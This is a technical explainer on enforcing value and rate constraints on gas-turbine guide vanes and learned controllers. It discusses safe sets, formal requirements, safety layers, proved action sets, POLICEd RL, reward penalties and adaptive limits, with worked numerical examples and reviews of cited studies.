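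A command that starts on the boundary, at −10 degrees, can reach only −25 by the end of the half-second, which leaves it 5 degrees outside the range. In each 20-millisecond step, the limit moves 0.8 degrees but the command can move only 0.6, so the command breaks the value constraint at the first step and falls another 0.2 degrees behind with each later step. If it moved fast enough to stay inside the range, it would break the rate constraint.

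Earlier, applying the rate limit to the schedule avoided a similar problem in the running example. That was acceptable because engineers choose the schedule, but they cannot slow the surge line in the same way.

One response is to decide in advance which constraint to relax. If the limit of 30 degrees per second exists to reduce wear and the ram can move at 45, a brief breach is better than a surge. If 30 is as fast as the ram can go, a command that changes faster achieves nothing, because the vanes will lag behind it. The worksheet should therefore record whether a rate limit protects a part or is the fastest the part can move.

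Kurd and colleagues face this conflict when their system replaces one controller's behaviour with another while the engine is running. They propose smoothing functions that change the old output to the new one gradually so that, for example, the exhaust nozzle does not open too fast. The smoothing must finish while the new plan is still valid. This protects the hardware, but the output may be outside its new limits until the transition ends.

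The other response is to keep the command away from the boundary before the disturbance. If the command starts at −15 degrees instead of −10, it reaches −30 just as the limit does. If it also takes 0.1 seconds to react, it has to start 3 degrees lower, at −18. A command of −12 degrees before the disturbance is within its limits and may not be moving, but it is already unsafe because no permitted sequence of commands can stay within the limits once the disturbance occurs.

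### States from which every constraint can still be met

Control engineers call a set of states that avoids this trap a *robust controlled invariant set*. Every state in such a set $C$ meets the constraints, and from each one the controller has at least one permitted action that keeps the next state in $C$, whatever disturbance occurs. The same is then true of the next state, so the controller can keep meeting every constraint indefinitely. The largest such set contains every starting state from which this is possible.

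To find the states from which the controller can keep the system within its constraints despite disturbances, engineers start with all states that meet the constraints now. They remove any state from which a disturbance could force the system out of this set in one step, whatever the controller did. They then repeat the test on the remaining set until no more states are removed.

Liu and Ozay (2023), in *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control*, give a simple case that engineers can solve by hand. With numbers filled in for illustration, it is

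$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t + d_t,$$

where the controller's action $u_t$ can be at most 0.6 in either direction, the disturbance $d_t$ at most 0.2, and $x$ must stay between −10 and 10. Left alone, $x$ moves 10 per cent further from zero at each step. If $x$ is 4, it grows to 4.4, the controller brings it down to 3.8, and the worst disturbance returns it to 4. If $x$ is 5, the same sequence ends at 5.1. The controller is now losing ground, and under the worst disturbances $x$ leaves the permitted range after 19 steps. The largest safe set is therefore

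$$\lvert x \rvert \le \frac{0.6 - 0.2}{1.1 - 1} = 4,$$

less than half of the permitted range. A constraint checker that looked only at the current value would find no fault with a state of 5 until it was far too late.

Liu and Ozay also apply the idea to the blade pitch of a wind turbine, where the constraints limit both value and rate. The state consists of the rotor's speed relative to a nominal speed, the sum of that difference over time, and the pitch angle. The pitch must stay between 4.53 degrees below and 10.47 degrees above its nominal angle. The controller chooses the change in pitch at each step, and the constraints limit that change as well. The wind is the disturbance.

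A pitch angle inside the range can still be unsafe at some rotor speeds. If the rotor is already fast and the blades must turn a long way to slow it, the limit on how far they can turn in each step may prevent them from slowing it in time. The safe set is therefore a region in three dimensions, and engineers can't describe it with separate limits on speed and pitch.

The turbine can also measure approaching wind with lidar, a laser instrument, and begin to turn the blades before a gust arrives. Liu and Ozay found that knowing the wind up to four steps ahead enlarged the region of turbine states from which the controller could meet its constraints, but looking further ahead did not enlarge it further.

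In the simple example, Liu and Ozay's formula shows that a controller that knows the next four disturbances can start from states as far out as 5.3 instead of 4, but only if those disturbances push in a helpful direction. With the worst possible forecast, the limit is still 4. For guide vanes, the pilot's thrust demand could serve as a forecast because it arrives before the engine changes speed, but it would not predict a sudden disturbance in the incoming air.

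The turbine model and its constraints come from earlier experiments. *Implementation of Advanced Wind Turbine Controllers for Scaled Turbine Testing* (2022) describes two series of wind tunnel tests on a small turbine. The controller used in the autumn of 2018 had no built-in constraints. For the tests a year later, the engineers used model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. Each plan can include the actuator's limits. Liu and Ozay's own result is a calculation that assumes a linear model and perfectly accurate wind measurements.

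These sets also become harder to calculate as the number of state variables grows. For a car model with four state variables, one of Liu and Ozay's algorithms took about 12 minutes just to estimate how much a forecast helps. An engine with three interacting controllers has many more variables. A team may have to settle for a fixed safety margin inside each limit, such as the 3 degrees of allowances in the vane example. *SMOF*, a framework for safety monitors on autonomous robots, uses such margins to generate rules from a hazard analysis. A margin is simpler to check than a calculated set, but it has to suit the worst combination of conditions, so it will be needlessly strict in the others.

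### Tracing and testing each constraint

Each constraint needs an identifier, a link to its row in the table, the reasoning behind its number and the name of the part that must meet it, so that an engineer who finds a limit of −34.7 degrees in a program two years later can tell where it came from. Some constraints have no row because they come from other sources. The University of York's *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour* describes a quarry with driverless machines, where engineers turned measures from a HAZOP study and fault trees into safety requirements and took other requirements from safety standards.

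In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) worked from 14 requirements in ordinary English and 20 outline test cases, which an industrial partner gave them for the software controller of a civil aircraft engine. They rewrote the requirements with FRET, a NASA tool that accepts sentences whose parts follow a fixed order: an optional scope, a condition, the component responsible, the word "shall", an optional time limit and the required response.

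The fixed form exposed gaps in the requirements. One began "Under sensor faults", which the researchers first recorded as an undefined true-or-false variable. The test cases showed that it meant a sensor that was off by up to a set percentage or returned no value. Under the same requirement, the controller had to meet its "control objectives". After discussion, the researchers and their partner narrowed these to how long the engine takes to settle after a change, how far it overshoots and how much error remains, and the researchers wrote a separate requirement for each. By the end, the 14 original requirements had 28 more detailed ones beneath them. The work took ten months of monthly meetings.

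The partner had also left out when the requirement should apply. In the final version, the requirement takes effect when the difference between a reference value and the observed one exceeds a threshold, and lasts until the difference falls below a second threshold. The ice constraint could use the same form: *when the position gap has exceeded 3 degrees for 0.4 seconds, the fuel controller shall, until the gap is below 1 degree, limit the increase in fuel flow.* With a single threshold, the restriction could switch on and off repeatedly as the gap hovered around 3 degrees.

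FRET lets one detailed requirement belong to several general ones. That suits the vane table, where a single check on hydraulic pressure may serve three rows. However, the link is only a label. A detailed requirement inherits no definitions from the general one, so an engineer who changes a general requirement still has to update the detailed ones by hand.

Each constraint then needs a test that tries to break it. Farrell and colleagues' test cases list the conditions beforehand, the input and the expected result. Four constraints for the vanes might have these tests:

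| Constraint | Source row | Responsible part | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 degrees further open than the schedule | "More" value | Vane controller | Vary the speed from 65 to 100 per cent with the sensor reading 0.5 points high |
| At most 0.6 degrees per step | "More" rate | Vane controller | Make the speed reading flicker by 0.2 points near full speed |
| Fallback after 0.14 seconds | "No" value | Backup controller | Stop the main program during an acceleration |
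| Limited fuel increase while the vanes are out of position | "No" rate, caused by ice | Fuel controller | Hold the vanes at −16.3 degrees, slow the engine to 70 per cent, then demand thrust |

If the disturbance in a test is too small, a controller with no rate protection can pass. Near full speed, a flicker of 0.1 points moves the command by 0.575 degrees, just within the limit, so the controller would pass. A flicker of 0.2 points would move the command by 1.15 degrees, and the controller would fail.

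Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. FRET can also translate requirements into formal logic and produce conditions that other software checks against a model of the controller. According to *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021), a companion paper, the structured sentences let engineers and specialists in formal methods work on the same requirements without a steep learning curve. A controller can pass a formal check even if the limit in the requirement is wrong. Suppose each degree of vane error really removes 0.5 points of surge margin instead of 0.25. The vanes can then be only 4 degrees too far open, before subtracting the allowances, and a controller proven to stay within 5 degrees of the schedule can still take the engine below its required margin.

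## How can a controller that learns be kept within the constraints?

Engineers cannot rely on past tests of a network that is still learning, so they need a way to enforce the limits while it runs. They can build the limits into the network, correct each command before it reaches the actuator, allow only actions that a proof covers, or train the network to turn back as it nears a limit. They can also penalise violations during training, which is the easiest method to set up but gives the weakest assurance. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, where the score for each action is called the reward.

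### Limits inside the network

The Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN) from the running example has built-in limits. Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, based it on an existing type of network that engineers can read as a list of if-then rules. One rule for the vanes might be "if the speed is about 70 per cent, set the angle to −39.7 degrees".

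The word "about" makes the rule fuzzy. Suppose the rule has full weight at 70 per cent speed and its weight falls steadily to zero at 65 and 75, where the neighbouring rules take over. The command is the weighted average of the rules' angles:

$$u(x) = \frac{\sum_i m_i(x)\,c_i}{\sum_i m_i(x)},$$

where $m_i(x)$ is the weight of rule $i$ at speed $x$ and $c_i$ is its angle. Weights are never negative, so the command always lies between the smallest and largest angles of the rules that apply. If engineers limit each rule's angle, they limit the command too.

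With the 5-degree limits derived earlier, the rule for 70 per cent may use any angle from −44.7 to −34.7 degrees, and the rule for 75 per cent any angle from −38.8 to −28.8. At 72.5 per cent, both rules have equal weight, so the command can't exceed −31.75 degrees, 5 degrees above the schedule, whatever examples the controller is trained on.

These limits do not constrain the rate. Suppose learning moves the first rule to −34.7 degrees and the second to −38.8. Both angles are within their limits, but the vanes now close as the engine speeds up from 70 to 75 per cent, which is a "reverse" rate. Engineers can prevent this by requiring each rule's angle to be at least as open as the angle for the next lower speed.

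At the other extreme, angles of −44.7 and −28.8 degrees make the command rise by 3.2 degrees per percentage point of speed, nearly three times as steeply as the schedule. If the speed reading changes by 0.2 points in one step, the command then moves 0.63 degrees and exceeds the 0.6-degree rate limit. The rules therefore need a limit on the difference between neighbouring angles, or the controller needs a separate rate limit.

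The controller learns in two stages. Before it enters service, training can add rules, and engineers read and correct them between rounds. At this stage, Kurd and Kelly limited a new rule from 29 degrees to at most 20. In service, the network can't add rules, and learning only adjusts the numbers inside the existing ones. The range of speeds that each rule covers also needs limits. If two neighbouring rules shrank until neither covered 72.5 per cent, every weight at that speed would be zero and the formula would have no answer, which is a "no" value.

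Kurd and Kelly report from tests on a simulated engine that the network is more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. Kurd and colleagues also cite earlier fuzzy controllers for the vanes, fuel and nozzle that outperformed linear and polynomial schedules, for example on thrust, so a controller with readable rules need not perform worse. The safety argument depends on the limits, not on a count of violations in the simulation, and any mistake in the limits carries over to the controller.

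A rule that covers a wide range of speeds is hard to limit. Between 75 and 92 per cent speed, the schedule changes by almost 20 degrees, so no single angle stays within 5 degrees of it across that range. Engineers therefore have to work out how the neighbouring rules will bring the average back towards the schedule. Each extra input makes this harder because it multiplies the number of rules. The limits also stay fixed in service, even if the engine changes.

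### Correcting each command

Most networks do not break down into readable rules. Engineers can leave such a network as it is and put a short calculation between it and the actuator. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) calls this calculation a safety layer. The layer passes a command through unchanged if it meets the constraint, and otherwise sends the nearest command that does.

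Let $\hat{u}$ be the list of commands from the network and $u$ the corrected list. Suppose the quantity to be limited will be $c + g^\top u$ after the next step. Here $c$ is the part that the commands don't affect, and $g$ lists how strongly each command affects the rest. The layer has to find

$$\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - \hat{u} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + g^\top u \le C.$$

If $\hat{u}$ breaks the constraint, the nearest permitted point is on the boundary, and the shortest path to it runs straight along $g$. So $u = \hat{u} - \lambda g$ for some positive number $\lambda$. Putting this into the boundary equation gives

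$$c + g^\top \hat{u} - \lambda\, g^\top g = C, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c + g^\top \hat{u} - C}{g^\top g}.$$

The numerator is the violation that the original commands would cause. If it is negative, the commands were already safe, and the layer sets $\lambda$ to zero. With several constraints, the layer calculates $\lambda$ for each and applies only the largest correction. Dalal and colleagues prove that this gives the nearest safe commands if any exist and at most one constraint limits them.

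For the vane angle alone, $c$ is 0 and $g$ is 1 for the upper limits, and the correction moves the command to the nearest permitted angle. The angles below are in degrees, and the first three rows are for 70 per cent speed.

| Last command | Value limits | Rate limits | Network's output | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −39.0 | −44.7 to −34.7 | −39.6 to −38.4 | −39.4 | −39.4 |
| −39.0 | −44.7 to −34.7 | −39.6 to −38.4 | −36.0 | −38.4 |
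| −35.0 | −44.7 to −34.7 | −35.6 to −34.4 | −33.0 | −34.7 |
| −10.0 | −40.0 to −10.8 | −10.6 to −9.4 | −10.0 | −10.8, which breaks the rate limit |

In the third row the value limit requires a correction of 1.7 degrees and the rate limit 1.4, so the larger correction satisfies both. The last row is the earlier case in which a disturbance lowers the upper limit faster than the vanes may move, so no command meets both limits. The formula still produces an answer, because the uncorrected command violates the value limit by 0.8 degrees and is within the rate limit. The program therefore has to check the corrected command against every limit before sending it, and apply the team's decision about which limit to relax if they can't all be met.

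The formula does more when two commands affect the same quantity. Suppose the surge margin is 6.8 per cent and must stay at 6.6. Each degree of vane opening costs 0.25 points of margin, and each extra percentage point of fuel costs 0.2. The learned controllers ask for 0.6 degrees and 1 point of fuel, which would cost 0.35 points and leave the margin 0.15 too low. Then

$$\lambda = \frac{0.15}{0.25^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.46,$$

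and the layer reduces the opening to 0.23 degrees and the extra fuel to 0.71 points. This is the "nearest" command only because the calculation treats one degree of vane angle as equal to one point of fuel. If the aircraft needs thrust urgently, the team may prefer to count a change in fuel more heavily, so that the layer takes more of the correction from the vanes.

An engineer may not know $g$. Dalal and colleagues train a small neural network to estimate it from records of what happened after each action, and use the current reading of the limited quantity as $c$. When they held one random action for a whole trial instead of drawing a new one at each step, the estimates fitted the records better but the safety layer worked less well. Varied data seems to matter more than a low average error. For an engine, that data would have to come from a simulator or a test bed, since nobody would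 send random vane commands in flight.

Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the program set the velocity of a ball, which had to follow a moving target while staying on a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fired a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target without touching the walls. The researchers trained the program ten times on each task and tested it after every training episode. They counted no violations in the 40 runs with the safety layer. The layer also sped up learning. The spaceship program learned to reach its target only with the layer, because collisions otherwise kept ending its attempts.

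Part of this success came from a safety margin. The layer began to correct the ball 0.1 units from the edge of a cube one unit across, and the spaceship 0.05 units from the walls. A spaceship has inertia, so a correction at the wall itself would be too late. The margin has to compensate for the fact that the formula predicts only one step ahead.

A safety layer can need a large margin to keep a learned controller within the constraints. In Liu and Ozay's unstable system, the safe set ends at $x = 4$, but a one-step safety layer with no extra margin would accept a zero action from the learned controller until $x$ reached about 8.9, even if the layer allowed for the worst disturbance.

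### Allowing only actions that a proof covers

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use a proof to look ahead. Engineers write equations for the machine and list the conditions under which each action is permitted. They then use a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that no sequence of permitted actions leads to an unsafe state. The learning program can choose any permitted action.

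Their example is a car that follows another. Let $p$ be the gap between the cars and $v$ the rate at which it changes, which is negative when the gap is closing. The program may accelerate towards the leading car only if

$$p + vT - \tfrac{1}{2}BT^2 \ge \frac{(v - BT)^2}{2A}.$$

$T$ is the longest time until the next decision, $B$ is the acceleration towards the leader and $A$ is the braking. The left side is the gap that will remain at the next decision. The right side is the distance the car will then need in order to stop closing in on the leader.

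Suppose a car is closing at 10 metres per second, with $B$ = 2 and $A$ = 5 metres per second squared and $T$ = 1 second. It may accelerate from 50 metres away, because the gap at the next decision would be 39 metres and it would need 14.4 metres to brake. From 25 metres it may not accelerate, because only 14 metres would remain, even though it has not yet broken any limit and could still brake safely in 10 metres. A similar proof for the vanes would rule out the command of −12 degrees in the earlier disturbance example.

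While the program runs, the method, Justified Speculative Control, checks each proposed action against a list of permitted ones and compares what the machine has just done with what the equations predicted. As long as the machine's behavior matches the predictions, the program may use only permitted actions, and Fulton and Platzer prove that every state it reaches is safe, even during training. If the behavior doesn't match, the proof no longer applies and the program may try any action.

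In the experiments, Fulton and Platzer trained the follower car with and without these checks and then ran the result from 12,848 starting situations. In half of the tests they also made the equations wrong, by shifting the car's position unexpectedly in 5 per cent of steps. After 100,000 training steps, the results were:

| Equations | Training | Crashes | Loses the leading car | Follows steadily |
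|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | With checks | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Correct | Without checks | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Wrong in 5 per cent of steps | With checks | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Wrong in 5 per cent of steps | Without checks | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The checks removed almost all the crashes, but the controller still lost the leading car in 96 per cent of cases. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unchecked version, but by their own counts it did so more often. The unchecked version also did badly, so the learning program was weak to begin with, and a better one might make more of the same permitted actions.

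Letting the program try any action when the equations fail would be dangerous in an engine. If ice locks the vanes, the second check detects that they have not moved as predicted, and the method then lifts its restrictions when the engine is most at risk. Fulton and Platzer also tested a version that rewards the program for returning to conditions the equations describe. With unexpected shifts in half of the steps, it reduced crashes from 41 to 34. For the vanes, a fixed fallback schedule and a limit on fuel would be a better response to the same warning.

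The proof also assumes that the program can observe the machine's whole state. A follower car can measure the gap, but an engine controller usually has to estimate the engine's surge margin. Kurd and colleagues propose a related check for their adaptive engine, in which software tests each new controller on a detailed engine model before accepting it. They warn that checking every candidate takes time and relies heavily on the model.

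### Training the controller to turn back

Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) object in *POLICEd RL* that safety layers need a precise model of the machine. Their method needs only a simulator or a real machine to sample from. They define a buffer of states just inside the limit and train the network so that its commands always push the machine back out of the buffer, away from the limit.

Checking every state in the buffer would be impossible for an ordinary network. Bouvier and colleagues therefore make the network affine in the buffer, so each command is a constant plus fixed multiples of the measurements. Any point in a box-shaped buffer is a weighted average of its corners. If the machine is affine too, its rate of movement towards the limit at that point is the same weighted average of the rates at the corners. So if the machine moves away from the limit at every corner, it does so everywhere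 in the buffer.

Real machines are only approximately affine, so Bouvier and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$, the largest error in the rate of movement towards the limit, and require that rate to be $-2\varepsilon$ or lower at each corner. One $\varepsilon$ covers the error at the corners and the other the error at points between them.

For the vanes, let $e$ be the number of degrees by which they are too far open, with a limit of 5 and a buffer from 4 to 5. The vanes can move at 30 degrees per second and the schedule at 7, so $e$ can rise by at most 0.74 degrees in a 20-millisecond step. It can't jump over the buffer. Suppose the network commands the vanes' rate $r$, and $\varepsilon$ is 1 degree per second. Since $e$ changes at the rate $r - r^*$, the network must satisfy

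$$r \le r^* - 2$$

at every corner. If the engine is slowing and the schedule is closing at 7 degrees per second, the vanes must close at 9 or faster. If the engine is accelerating and the schedule is opening at 7, they may still open, but at no more than 5. The corners combine the highest and lowest values of $e$, engine speed and $r^*$, so there are eight to check.

This works only if the command acts directly on the rate of the limited quantity. If the network controlled the force on a heavy ram instead, the vanes could coast past the limit after the force reversed. Bouvier and colleagues ran into this problem when balancing a pole on a moving cart. Pushing the cart speeds up or slows the pole's rotation, so they could guarantee a limit on its speed of rotation but not on its angle. The trained network still kept the angle within its limit from a wider range of starting positions than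 an ordinary network did.

Each added measurement doubles the number of corners, from eight for three measurements to more than a million for twenty. If the team underestimates $\varepsilon$, the guarantee fails. Training may also never produce a network that meets the condition, but the team can detect this by checking the corners before using the network. The published version handles one limit at a time.

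Bouvier and colleagues compared their method with others on a simulated robot arm, which had to reach a target without its tip entering a forbidden region. They ran each trained controller for 500 episodes. The other methods included TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that they also used to train their own networks; CPO, which limits the average amount of violation; and PPO-Barrier, which learns from experience where the safe region ends.

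| Method | Episodes without a violation (per cent) | Target reached without a violation (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| POLICEd, trained with penalties | 100 | 93.4 |
| POLICEd, trained without penalties | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| PPO-Barrier | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| CPO | 89.9 | 2.0 |
| TD3, trained with penalties | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| TD3, trained without penalties | 53.4 | 48.8 |

CPO looks fairly safe in the first column, but it almost never reached the target. The two POLICEd rows show that an affine region does not improve safety by itself. The network's commands in that region must also point away from the limit, which the network learned here from the penalties.

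### Penalising violations

With ordinary penalties, engineers subtract points from the reward whenever the controller breaks a constraint. They can do this for any row of the table, including oscillation and abrupt changes. For example, a penalty on the difference between successive commands encourages smooth movement.

The weakness is that the program learns to raise its total reward, and the penalty for a violation is only one part of that total. Suppose that opening the vanes too far earns 1 point for extra thrust but has a 2 per cent chance of causing a surge, which loses 10 points. The expected loss is only 0.2 points, so the program gets a higher reward by breaking the limit. A penalty of 100 points would make this violation a net loss, but one with a 0.5 per cent chance of surge would still be a net gain.

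Engineers can penalise crossing the limit itself, whether or not the engine surges. In theory, a large enough penalty makes the best possible controller safe, but training only approximates that controller. If one command in a thousand breaks the limit and incurs a 10-point penalty, the average penalty is 0.01 points per command, which may be too small to influence training much. The controller also learns about a penalty mainly by incurring it, so it may remain unsafe in conditions that rarely occur in training. Restricting the average number of violations doesn't guarantee safety either, because an average of one per flight could mean none in 99 flights and 100 in the next.

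Dalal and colleagues tested penalties that began at six distances from the edge in their ball and spaceship tasks. At every distance, a substantial share of episodes still ended in a violation, and no distance was best for all the tasks. On the robot arm, TD3 did worse with penalties than without them, in both safety and reaching the target. A larger penalty is not always safer, because penalties can make training unstable.

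*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent case, in which a simulated delivery vehicle has to reach a destination, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in zones that could damage its cargo. The team began with a HAZOP study, which found that about 20 time steps in such zones could create a substantial risk. They required the vehicle to stay in the zones no longer than that, to reach its destination in at least 60 per cent of missions and to collide in at most 10 per cent. They then set penalties of 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 points for a collision.

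In 1,000 trials with random layouts, the trained vehicle reached its destination 60.2 per cent of the time, collided 7.56 per cent of the time and spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. The team judged that it met the requirements. A separate verification team then ran 500 more random trials and 250 that began close to the obstacle:

| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
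|---|---|---|---|
| Destination reached | At least 60 per cent | 60.8 per cent | 57.6 per cent |
| Collisions | At most 10 per cent | 5.4 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.51 | 23.48 |

The vehicle failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should revise its training and test plans. Even the random trials do not establish that the vehicle met the limit on unsafe zones, because that limit applies to each mission and an average of 15.51 steps is compatible with many missions of 30 or 40. A requirement that allows collisions in 10 per cent of missions is also very different from a constraint on every command.

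Another problem is that the paper's reward formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, so as printed it would reward collisions. The low collision rate suggests that this is a printing error and not a fault in the program. A team could still find this kind of mistake by applying the guide word "reverse" to the penalty term.

Imrie and colleagues suggest that if later tests showed similar failures, the team might add a shield that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The penalties would then mainly train the controller to need fewer corrections.

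### Covering the whole vane table

Penalties can discourage every deviation in the vane table but enforce none of its limits. The other methods can enforce some of them:

| Row | Limits on rules (SCANN) | Command correction | Proved actions | Buffer (POLICEd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More" and "less" value | Yes | Yes | Yes | One limit at a time |
| "No" value | Prevents gaps between rules only | No | No | No |
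| "Reverse" value | Yes, through the value limits | Yes | Yes | Only if it crosses the chosen limit |
| "More" rate | Only if the speed reading is steady | Yes | Yes | No |
| "No" and "reverse" rate | "Reverse", if the rules' angles are in order | Yes, if it knows the intended direction | Yes, if the model includes it | No |
| Oscillation | No | Yes, with a record of recent commands | Yes, if the model includes recent commands | No |
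| Vanes stuck after a correct command | No | No | Detects the mismatch | No |

"Less" rate is left out because it has no constraint of its own. A missing command still needs the timer and fallback described earlier, and stuck vanes still need a limit on how quickly the fuel controller adds fuel.

Oscillation is the least obvious entry under command correction, because a single command can't oscillate. The layer can keep a running total of the excess travel over the last 2 seconds and limit the next movement to what remains of the 6-degree allowance. In the earlier example of the 2-degree swing, a command that starts from the middle uses up the allowance in 0.375 seconds and stops 2 degrees too far closed, where it stays until the first movements drop out of the 2-second window. This cuts the travel in each window from 32 degrees to 6, but while the allowance is used up, the vanes can't correct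 an existing error, even if the schedule starts to move.

For the vanes, a sensible combination would be limits on the rules, where the network has readable ones, followed by a correction that covers value, rate and travel. The correction should be the last calculation before the actuator, because a smoothing filter after it could hold back a command that the correction had just moved inside a falling limit. The correction and the network should not share a speed sensor, because one that reads high would raise both the command and its upper limit.

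## Does the table stay valid when the machine or the controller changes?

The limits in the vane table are valid only for one engine, one controller and one set of operating conditions. The 5-degree limit on opening at 70 per cent speed, for example, depends on where the compressor surges, how quickly the vanes respond and how much surge margin the engine needs. If any of these changes, the controller can keep to the limit and still endanger the engine. The figures below continue the example derivation of that limit.

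| Change | What no longer holds | Effect on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Wear lowers the pressure ratio at which surge begins by 1 per cent | The spare margin is 0.9 points instead of 2 | The limit should be 0.7 degrees |
| A worn pump doubles the vanes' delay to 0.4 seconds | The allowance for delay is 2.8 degrees instead of 1.4 | The limit should be 3.6 degrees |
| A new processor sends a command every 10 milliseconds instead of 20 | 0.6 degrees per step now means 60 degrees per second | The rate limit is twice what the team intended |
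| Engineers retrain the network with inlet pressure as an extra input | No row covers a wrong pressure reading | A cause is missing |
| The aircraft needs all its thrust to avoid a collision | A 6.6 per cent surge margin is no longer the right objective | Keeping to the limits may cause the accident |

Learning makes some of these changes harder to notice, since a controller can hide wear by adapting to it. In the emergency, by contrast, nothing has broken, but the team's judgement about which risk matters most no longer applies.

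### Changing the limits in flight

Kurd and colleagues propose an engine control system that revises its own limits in flight. Their earlier network, SCANN, learns within fixed limits, and they warn that unexpected conditions can make those limits invalid at once. They distinguish "unexpected" conditions from "unknown" ones. For example, a safety team can foresee badly overheated turbine blades, even though they are unexpected on a well-maintained engine. The proposed system still needs an ordinary analysis to list every hazard beforehand, so it could revise the numbers in the vane table but would not add missing rows.

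For collision avoidance, they not only lower the surge margin objective from 6.6 to 1 per cent but also raise the figure for turbine blade temperature from 813°C to 1,730°C. The engine can then burn more fuel. In the running example, the compressor has a margin of 8.6 per cent at 70 per cent speed with its vanes on schedule. If the margin may fall to 1 per cent, extra fuel may multiply the pressure ratio by up to

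$$\frac{1.086}{1.01} \approx 1.075,$$

a rise of 7.5 per cent. The ordinary acceleration considered earlier raised it by 3 per cent.

This is safe only if the vanes really are on schedule. Under the normal limits they can be 8 degrees too far open, which costs 2 points of margin. The margin would then be

$$\frac{1.066}{1.075} - 1 \approx -0.8\%,$$

and the engine would surge while trying to avoid the collision. Relaxing the fuel limit therefore means tightening the vane limit at the same moment. Kurd and colleagues warn against treating each controller separately for this reason, and their system searches for new settings for all of them together.

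They divide the work between three layers of software:

| Layer | Task | During collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Goal management | Ranks the current risks, writes a "safety policy" and searches for controller settings that meet it | Puts the collision above surge and overheating, and seeks maximum thrust |
| Change management | Puts the new settings into effect and asks for another plan when the assumptions behind the current one fail | Moves the controllers from the old settings to the new |
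| Component control | Runs the vane, fuel and nozzle controllers and reports their health and faults | Carries out the plan |

The search uses a genetic algorithm. To save time, it starts from a catalogue of scenarios and solutions that engineers have partly prepared. A detailed engine model predicts the immediate and near-future effects of each candidate, and a function called a safety discriminator accepts or rejects the candidate. Each plan stays valid only for a limited time, because the engine keeps changing during the search. For instance, the turbine blades may pass their temperature limit while the software looks for a way to slow an overspeeding shaft.

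A faulty sensor could make the software choose a policy for the wrong situation, and an inaccurate model could make it accept a dangerous plan. The smoothing functions described earlier should prevent a spike in the output when the limits change. Returning to normal limits is probably harder than relaxing them. A command that met the normal limits still meets the relaxed ones, but an engine running with 1 per cent of surge margin would be outside the normal limits as soon as they returned, so the fuel has to come down first.

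The size of the emergency margin also matters. In one worked policy, Kurd and colleagues require more than 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If the controllers in the running example aimed for exactly 0.5 per cent, the 3 degrees of sensor, position and delay error could reduce the margin by 0.75 percentage points and cause a surge. With a 1 per cent target, the same errors would leave a margin of 0.25 points.

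The framework is a proposal. Kurd and colleagues illustrate the accept-or-reject step with a simulation of a Rolls-Royce engine that can include wear and actuator faults, but they leave the safety evidence for automatic policy-writing to later work.

### Fixed or revisable limits?

Engineers can review a fixed limit before the aircraft flies, trace it to a row of the table, test it and enforce it with a simple device. If software revises the limit after something has gone wrong, they also have to trust the sensors, the engine model, the search and the switch. The fault that makes a limit invalid may also cause the software to revise it incorrectly. For example, an iced temperature probe gives a false corrected speed, and software using that speed could move the vane limits in the wrong direction along with the command.

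A fixed limit can be the more dangerous choice when conditions change. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that excessive constraints might reduce overall safety. They also worry that a program that is never allowed to make mistakes could fail to learn which action is safest. They suggest letting it make mistakes in simulation, though they acknowledge that a simulation differs from the real environment.

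The same problem arises with automatic shutdowns. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, point out that shutting down a submarine's reactor after a pump failure is safe for the reactor but endangers the submarine. They trained a controller to keep a simulated cooling loop running without the pump by switching up to eight heaters that stood in for the reactor's heat. It had to produce as much power as possible without exceeding a temperature limit, even when the submarine tilted. When the researchers injected a fault that reduced the cooling, the controller turned more heaters off.

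In that simulation the controller changed its behaviour during the fault, but the temperature limit didn't need to change. This suggests a partial answer to Kurd and colleagues, which is that a fixed limit stays valid for longer if it applies to something close to the hazard. Compressor wear changes the largest safe vane angle, but a surge margin below zero still means surge. However, a position sensor can read the vane angle directly, while software has to estimate the surge margin from a model that may itself be out of date. Montana and colleagues' controller also depended on good measurements. They trained it with temperature errors of up to 1 kelvin, and it couldn't keep the temperature below the limit when they tested it with larger errors.

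As a compromise, a HAZOP team could study several sets of limits in advance: one for normal running, another for collision avoidance, and perhaps others for low hydraulic pressure or a failed speed sensor. ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, describes a similar approach for factory machines, which may run in a degraded condition for a limited time if the manufacturer has documented that condition. Montana and colleagues suggest training separate controllers beforehand for different faults.

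Kurd and colleagues criticise an existing engine control method of this kind as too rigid, because a real emergency may fall between the prepared cases. The number of cases also doubles with each condition that can be present or absent, so five conditions give 32. A team can prepare fewer cases by using the strictest limit from each set, but that fails when the sets conflict, as when one fault requires less fuel and the emergency requires more.

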